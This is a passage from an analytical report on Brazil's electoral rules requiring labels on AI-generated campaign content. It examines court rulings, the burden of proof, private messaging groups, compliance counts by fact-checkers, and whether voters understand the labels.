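Article 125-B also requires platforms to draw up compliance plans with measures for each of their duties, progress indicators, and deadlines. A platform needs a plan to qualify to sell political promotion. Boselli and colleagues welcomed the plans but warned that they could become a formality without a clear duty to publish them. They also concluded that platforms that don't sell political promotion need no plan. The article's opening sentence addresses platforms in general, but the only consequence the article sets for lacking a plan affects platforms that want to sell political promotion.

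### Proving that AI made the video

The labelling duty applies only when AI or equivalent technology is used, so a complainant cannot prove a breach just by showing that a video is misleading. Leite and Azeredo searched the regional courts' case law for "artificial intelligence" and found 310 panel decisions from March to December 2024. The search excluded rulings by single judges, and some of the 310 decisions did not discuss the resolution at all. AI was therefore a frequent subject of litigation, but the count doesn't measure how often campaigns broke the rules. Leite and Azeredo examined fewer than ten decisions closely, and these differ on whether a court needs expert evidence.

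A judge in Minas Gerais found that a council candidate had posted an AI-manipulated video of an opponent. The judge barred the candidate from elections for eight years, ordered the loss of her mandate if she ever took a seat as a substitute, and fined her R$50,000, partly for repeatedly disobeying court orders. The regional court annulled the judgment because nobody had forensically examined the audio. The appeal judge saw signs of cutting but could not say with the necessary certainty that anyone had falsified the content, let alone used AI to do it.

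The regional court of Pernambuco did not require expert evidence in a case about videos that accused a councillor and the mayor of Ipojuca of crimes. A judge had fined two people R$20,000 for sharing the videos on Instagram and in WhatsApp groups. They objected that no forensic evidence showed they had made the videos. The court replied that sharing them was enough, and that anyone could notice the false speech laid over the pictures.

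These decisions are compatible because the manipulation was obvious in Pernambuco but uncertain in Minas Gerais, where the candidate also stood to lose far more. Together, however, they favour skilled forgers, since a convincing fake requires an examination that may not be finished before the vote.

Even when an edit is obvious, it may be unclear whether AI was used. In São Paulo, mayor Ricardo Nunes's campaign published a video edited to show his rival Pablo Marçal in a prison cell. The regional court found no breach of the labelling duty because the video was a "mere overlay of images" and not AI capable of misleading voters. Calling it a mere overlay is a sound reason if the campaign used ordinary editing software. But the court's reference to misleading voters is doubtful, because Article 9º-B expressly covers AI-made overlays and does not require deception.

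The TSE responded to these difficulties in 2026 with Article 9º-I. If proving digital manipulation would be excessively difficult for the complainant, a judge may shift the burden of proof to the accused, giving reasons for the decision. The accused must then show how AI was used and at which stages of production, and prove that the information is true. In a case like the one in Minas Gerais, the candidate might have to produce the original recording and explain the cuts.

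A judge can shift the burden of proof, and Boselli and colleagues fear that campaigns will use this power against authentic material. Someone who filmed a rival on a phone may have no record proving that AI wasn't used, and someone who reposted the clip never had access to the original. Many AI tools keep no verifiable log of what they produced, and automatic detectors make too many errors to be relied on alone. The main safeguard is the judge's duty to give reasons. A cautious judge would ask for a concrete sign of manipulation before shifting the burden, although the provision does not require one.

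Electoral lawyer Alberto Rollo, quoted in The Rio Times, supported the change but thought some disputes would still be impossible to resolve during a campaign, even with forensic analysis. Article 9º-J may help a little by letting electoral courts sign agreements with universities and other bodies that have digital forensics experts. The parties to a case can still hire their own experts.

### Private messages and large groups

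The duty is harder to enforce when an unlabelled video circulates on WhatsApp, because private conversation is not electoral propaganda. In 2024 the regional courts decided such cases mainly by the size of the audience. Leite and Azeredo describe a case in Sergipe where someone faked a mayoral candidate's voice in a video to make him praise an opponent. The court accepted that the video was manipulated but found no breach, because there was no evidence that it had spread widely beyond the WhatsApp groups.

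The court in Maranhão reached the opposite result for a group of more than 700 members. It treated the group as open because its members were strangers brought together by an interest in local affairs, including politics. In the Pernambuco case, screenshots showed WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" notice on some messages. The court accepted the notices and the number of groups as proof that the videos had gone viral.

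IDP's review of regional deepfake rulings up to 19 September 2024 devotes a chapter to whether content in private groups must go viral before the rules apply. This remains unclear under the 2026 text, because its exemption for private messages sets no maximum size for a "restricted group" and does not mention forwarding. A party's own messages fall outside the exemption because a party is not an individual. It is unclear whether the exemption covers a volunteer who posts the party's unlabelled video in a neighbourhood group with 300 members. Erick Beyruth, a researcher at PUC São Paulo, warned in The Rio Times that the wording gives the impression that messaging services are immune from electoral rules.

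Audience size is a reasonable test of whether a message is propaganda, but it is a poor test of whether the message needs a label, because the sender must add the label before knowing how many people will see the video. By the time a court can see that the video has gone viral, most recipients have watched it without a label.

### Early rulings in the 2026 campaign

The Sivis Institute, a Brazilian organization that monitors election rulings on free expression, examined 666 cases from 17 to 29 August 2026, around the start of the official campaign. Desideri (2026), in *Regras do TSE para IA e redes estão sendo aplicadas contra jornalistas*, reports that 108 were relevant to the institute's subjects. Of these, 46 involved AI, 72 concerned early propaganda and 24 concerned disinformation, with some cases in more than one category. The AI cases include disputes over deepfakes and other matters,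 so the figure is not a count of missing labels. Archegas (2026), in *Como a Justiça Eleitoral está aplicando as novas regras de IA?*, reported novel interpretations of the AI rules and difficulties in applying them.

Sivis found five decisions that applied technology rules beyond their original scope. In Piauí, the regional court fined a journalist, his broadcaster and a city councillor after the councillor claimed in a live interview that the Workers' Party had ties to criminal organizations. The court relied on a provision on manipulated content, although Desideri reports that the councillor had said the words and that the clips shared later were only excerpts.

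In Alagoas, the regional court fined a publisher over an article about a prospective candidate for governor and banned it from repeating the article's accusation. The court based the ban on the rule that platforms must block copies of content a court has already prohibited. Sivis worries that such rulings could turn narrow rules on technology into general standards of good behaviour for political speech. Extending the rules this way also makes penalties harder for campaigns to predict. It is still unclear whether a missing label alone can bring a fine.

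## Whether campaigns use labels and voters learn from them

Voters can learn from a label only if the campaign adds it and it stays on the material when people cut, repost or forward it. Voters then have to notice the label, understand it and change their beliefs in the way the TSE intended. Brazilian observatories and fact-checkers have counted labelled and unlabelled posts. These counts are evidence about whether campaigns add labels, but they are much less useful for judging whether the labels stay on or how voters respond to them.

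### A small study of TikTok in 2024

Transparência Eleitoral Brasil, an election-observation group, looked for AI in short TikTok videos from 4 September to 28 October 2024. In *Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras*, its coordinator, Ana Claudia Santano, explains that the group chose TikTok partly because Meta had just closed CrowdTangle, a free tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram.

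To find videos, the group searched TikTok for terms such as "IA" (AI) and "deepfakes" together with "eleições" (elections). It also monitored 975 accounts belonging to candidates, influencers and media channels, and worked with an observatory run by two Brazilian research organizations, Aláfia Lab and Data Privacy Brasil. It then ran the videos through TrueMedia, a free detector that estimates how likely it is that AI was involved, and was left with 20 suspected cases.

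Santano says most of the 20 were humorous or satirical, but she doesn't give an exact number or report how many had a label. She found none with enough reach to affect a race. She concludes that the TSE's rules suited the technical debate at that stage and that the results confirm the rules were initially effective. She also warns that a joke can break other laws. For example, some of the videos imagined a romance between Tabata Amaral and Pablo Marçal, two candidates for mayor of São Paulo, which she thinks might amount to the crime of gender-based political violence.

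The conclusion about effectiveness is too strong for this sample. A search for the word "deepfakes" finds videos whose posters mention deepfakes, so it easily misses fakes that everyone takes for real. Dividing the 20 videos by the 975 accounts also doesn't give a valid rate, because the keyword search and the partner observatory could supply videos from outside those accounts.

Other observers got the same impression of 2024. Election observers from Parlasur, the parliament of the South American trade bloc Mercosur, reported that people seldom used AI to create fake news. ITS Rio, a technology-policy institute, wrote in a guide for journalists that the predicted flood of deepfakes never came and that old-fashioned disinformation, such as clips taken out of context, remained the main problem. But this doesn't show that the rule kept AI-made fake news and deepfakes rare, since campaigns may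 have found the old methods cheaper and good enough.

### Labels on AI posts in 2026

The fact-checking agency Lupa found that AI-made false content in Brazil grew by 308% from 2024 to 2025, ahead of the next election, according to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026).

Two projects counted labels in 2026. The Aláfia Lab and Data Privacy Brasil observatory covered the months before the official campaign, when Article 3º-C already extended the AI rules to political content. *Flávio e PL lideram uso indevido de IA, diz observatório* (Balduino, 2026) reports that almost two-thirds of the observatory's 413 AI items had no label. Lupa's VigIA project covered the official campaign. *Deepfakes são maioria entre conteúdos de IA publicados antes das eleições* (Bezerra, 2026) gives the project's results up to 28 September, and *Brazil Study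 Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (The Rio Times, 2026) gives Lupa's count on the eve of the runoff.

| Project | Period in 2026 | AI items | Without a label | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aláfia Lab and Data Privacy Brasil | 1 January–16 August | 413 | Almost two-thirds | Balduino |
| Lupa | 16 August–28 September | 920 | 549 (60%) | Bezerra |
| Lupa | 16 August–24 October | 1,423 | 54% | The Rio Times |

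None of these figures is a compliance rate, which would require a list, or at least a random sample, of all the AI material that campaigns published. Nobody has such a list. Lupa started with 1,941 posts that looked suspicious. By the time of Bezerra's report, it had examined 972 of them, using three detection tools and then its researchers' judgment, and had confirmed AI in 920. A very good fake might never look suspicious enough to be collected, while a labelled post is easy to spot as AI. The true share without a label could be higher or lower than 60%.

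The two projects also collected different material. The observatory classified 250 of its items as satire and the other 163 as disinformation, so its collection seems to leave out ordinary campaign promotion. In Lupa's collection, promoting a candidate was the most common purpose, with 414 of the 920 items. Attacks made up about a quarter, as did humour or satire.

Lupa's figures allow a rough comparison between campaigns and other users. Official campaign accounts published about 225 of the 920 items (24.5%), and candidates and parties were responsible for 75 of the unlabelled items. If these two categories cover the same accounts, campaigns left the label off about a third of their AI posts, compared with about two-thirds for other users.

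The threat of a court case may explain some of that difference. Candidates are named, have lawyers and can lose their registration, while people behind anonymous accounts have much less to fear. Beatriz Farrugia, who led the Lupa research, told Bezerra that anonymous accounts and avatars make it hard to identify who is responsible. The difference may also arise because campaigns have professional staff who know the rules, while many supporters may never have heard of the duty.

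A third is still a lot for the people the rule addresses most directly. Crítica's *Levantamento aponta uso de IA sem identificação por candidatos* (2026) reports that Lupa had already found 37 unlabelled AI items on official accounts in the first eleven days of the campaign. Balduino reports that, in the observatory's pre-campaign data, Flávio Bolsonaro had 13 posts that were either unlabelled or disinformation, the most of any candidate. His party, the PL, had 28, the most of any party, while Lula's Workers' Party had four.

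The fall from 60% to 54% may reflect progress during the campaign. But Lupa still had almost a thousand suspicious posts to examine at the end of September, so some of the posts it added later could be older ones from that backlog.

Many of the posts probably should not have been online even with a label. Lupa classified 554 of the 920 as deepfakes, including 29 from candidates or parties. However, its definition (AI content that makes a real person appear to say or do something that never happened) doesn't exactly match the TSE's, and some of these posts may not have been electoral propaganda.

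Counting posts also gives a cartoon with fifty views the same weight as a widely watched fake endorsement. Verificado's *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026), published two days after the first round, described deepfakes of false endorsements as the most frequent use of AI in the campaign, with millions of views. Researchers would need to know how many views each post had, as well as whether it was labelled, to measure how often voters saw unlabelled AI content.

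### Labels that get lost on the way

A spoken notice at the start of a video disappears when someone trims the first three seconds. A label that appears only in the text of a post is lost when a viewer downloads the video and shares it. A label on the picture is more likely to survive, though cropping can remove it. Video must carry both the spoken notice and the on-screen label, so one may survive when the other is lost. Audio needs only the opening notice, so a clip from the middle of a radio spot has no label.

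Lupa found that posts from ordinary users lacked a label about twice as often as posts from campaigns. This could be because labels often get lost when people copy labelled videos, or because supporters made their own videos and never labelled them. Researchers would need to follow individual videos from the first post through the copies to distinguish between these explanations.

The law professor Diogo Rais, quoted in IstoÉ's *IA nas eleições* (2026), says that supporters commonly make electoral content on their own and that whoever publishes it is responsible for it. On that view, someone who publicly reposts a video with the notice trimmed off has to put the notice back, though few people are likely to know this. The duty doesn't apply to private messages, so people can remove a label there without breaking the rule.

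### What viewers make of a label

Voters seem to need help recognizing AI-generated content. In a survey by the communication lab Projeto Brief, fewer than half of the participants could tell that a video came from AI, although 70% thought that AI could be used to influence elections (Waldick Júnior, 2026, *Inteligência Artificial domina a campanha e representa risco para a eleição*). People can thus worry about AI in general and still fail to recognize it in a particular video, which is the problem labels are meant to solve.

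Voters may not notice a small label on AI content. Sérgio Lüdtke, editor-in-chief of the fact-checking project Comprova, told the programme covered by IstoÉ that people pay very poor attention on social media. AI content usually reaches them in fragments, without context, so they are easily misled.

A viewer who notices the label still has to work out what it means. "Made with artificial intelligence" on a picture of a planned hospital means that the building doesn't exist yet. On a video about crime, it may mean that AI drew the background while the statistics are correct. Voters can learn from the label how a campaign made something, but not whether it is true, which many will want to know. Brazil's notice must state that the content is fabricated or manipulated, which makes it a little more helpful than a bare "AI" tag, but it doesn't have to identify which part.

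Even when voters understand a label, the material may persuade them just as much. Bortolon (2026), in *Eleitores gerados por IA fazem campanha no TikTok*, describes AI-generated "voters" who declare their choice for president in videos with 7.4 million views. A viewer could know that none of these people exist and still feel that everybody is voting for the same candidate. The Bolsonaro avatar at the PL convention, which identified itself as an avatar, raised the same problem.

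A good test of whether voters learn from the labels would show randomly chosen Brazilian voters the same video with no notice, with a plain "made with AI", or with the full notice that the TSE requires. It would measure whether they remember the notice and what they now believe about the candidate, which counting posts can't show. Foreign experiments on simpler labels can help show whether voters notice a label, since size, position and duration probably matter in much the same way everywhere. They are a weaker guide to whether voters understand the TSE's notice, which is longer because it must also name the technology. A voter who has never heard of the software may learn nothing from its name.

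### The risks of partial labelling

Voters who get used to labels may start to assume that a video without one is real. That assumption would have been unreliable in 2026, because more than half of the AI posts in Lupa's collection had no label. Better compliance would reduce the number of such mistakes, but it could also make the remaining unlabeled fakes more convincing. Constant reminders about AI may also make people doubt genuine recordings, which would help politicians deny real footage of their misconduct.

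Labels could also hurt the campaigns that use them honestly. If voters take "manipulated" to mean "dishonest", a candidate who labels a harmless street scene loses some trust, while a rival who hides the same technique does so only if somebody notices. This is a real concern in Brazil because the notice uses the same words for a drawing of a hospital and an invented crime. A good experiment would therefore also measure viewers' opinions of the candidate who published the label and whether they believe a genuine video shown afterwards.

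Leite and Azeredo worry that voters will learn to ignore AI labels as they ignore cookie notices on websites. The comparison is fair. People click away cookie notices because they appear everywhere and seldom matter to what they are doing. Voters could come to treat AI labels the same way, because promotional material also needs a label and was the largest group in Lupa's collection. If every campaign obeyed, voters would see many labels on pleasant pictures of candidates and relatively few on anything that could mislead them. The exemptions for retouching and logos reduce this problem only somewhat.

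### What a label is good for if nobody reads it

The labeling rule could make enforcement easier even if voters come to ignore labels completely, as people often ignore cookie notices. A label is the campaign's own statement that it used AI, so an opponent who thinks the content breaks another rule no longer has to prove AI was used. If AI-generated content lacks a label, that is a ground for removing it whether or not it deceived anybody.

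A campaign that labels an illegal deepfake gives its opponents evidence that it used AI. Without the label, they may have to prove this themselves. Campaigns are therefore often safer leaving banned content unlabeled, so the duty gives them more reason to label lawful content than unlawful content.

The labelling duty may still discourage some deception. A campaign that planned to pass off an invented scene as real has to give up the plan, add a label that spoils the effect, or break the rule on a closely watched account. Araújo and Santos, in *Uso da inteligência artificial na propaganda eleitoral*, credit the electoral courts with intense efforts to limit the misuse of AI in 2024. But nobody can count the fakes that campaigns decided not to make, and Brazil has no comparable election without the rule. The lower share of unlabelled posts on official accounts is the best available hint that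 the rule deters campaigns. There is little sign that it deters anonymous users, who published much of the unlabelled material.
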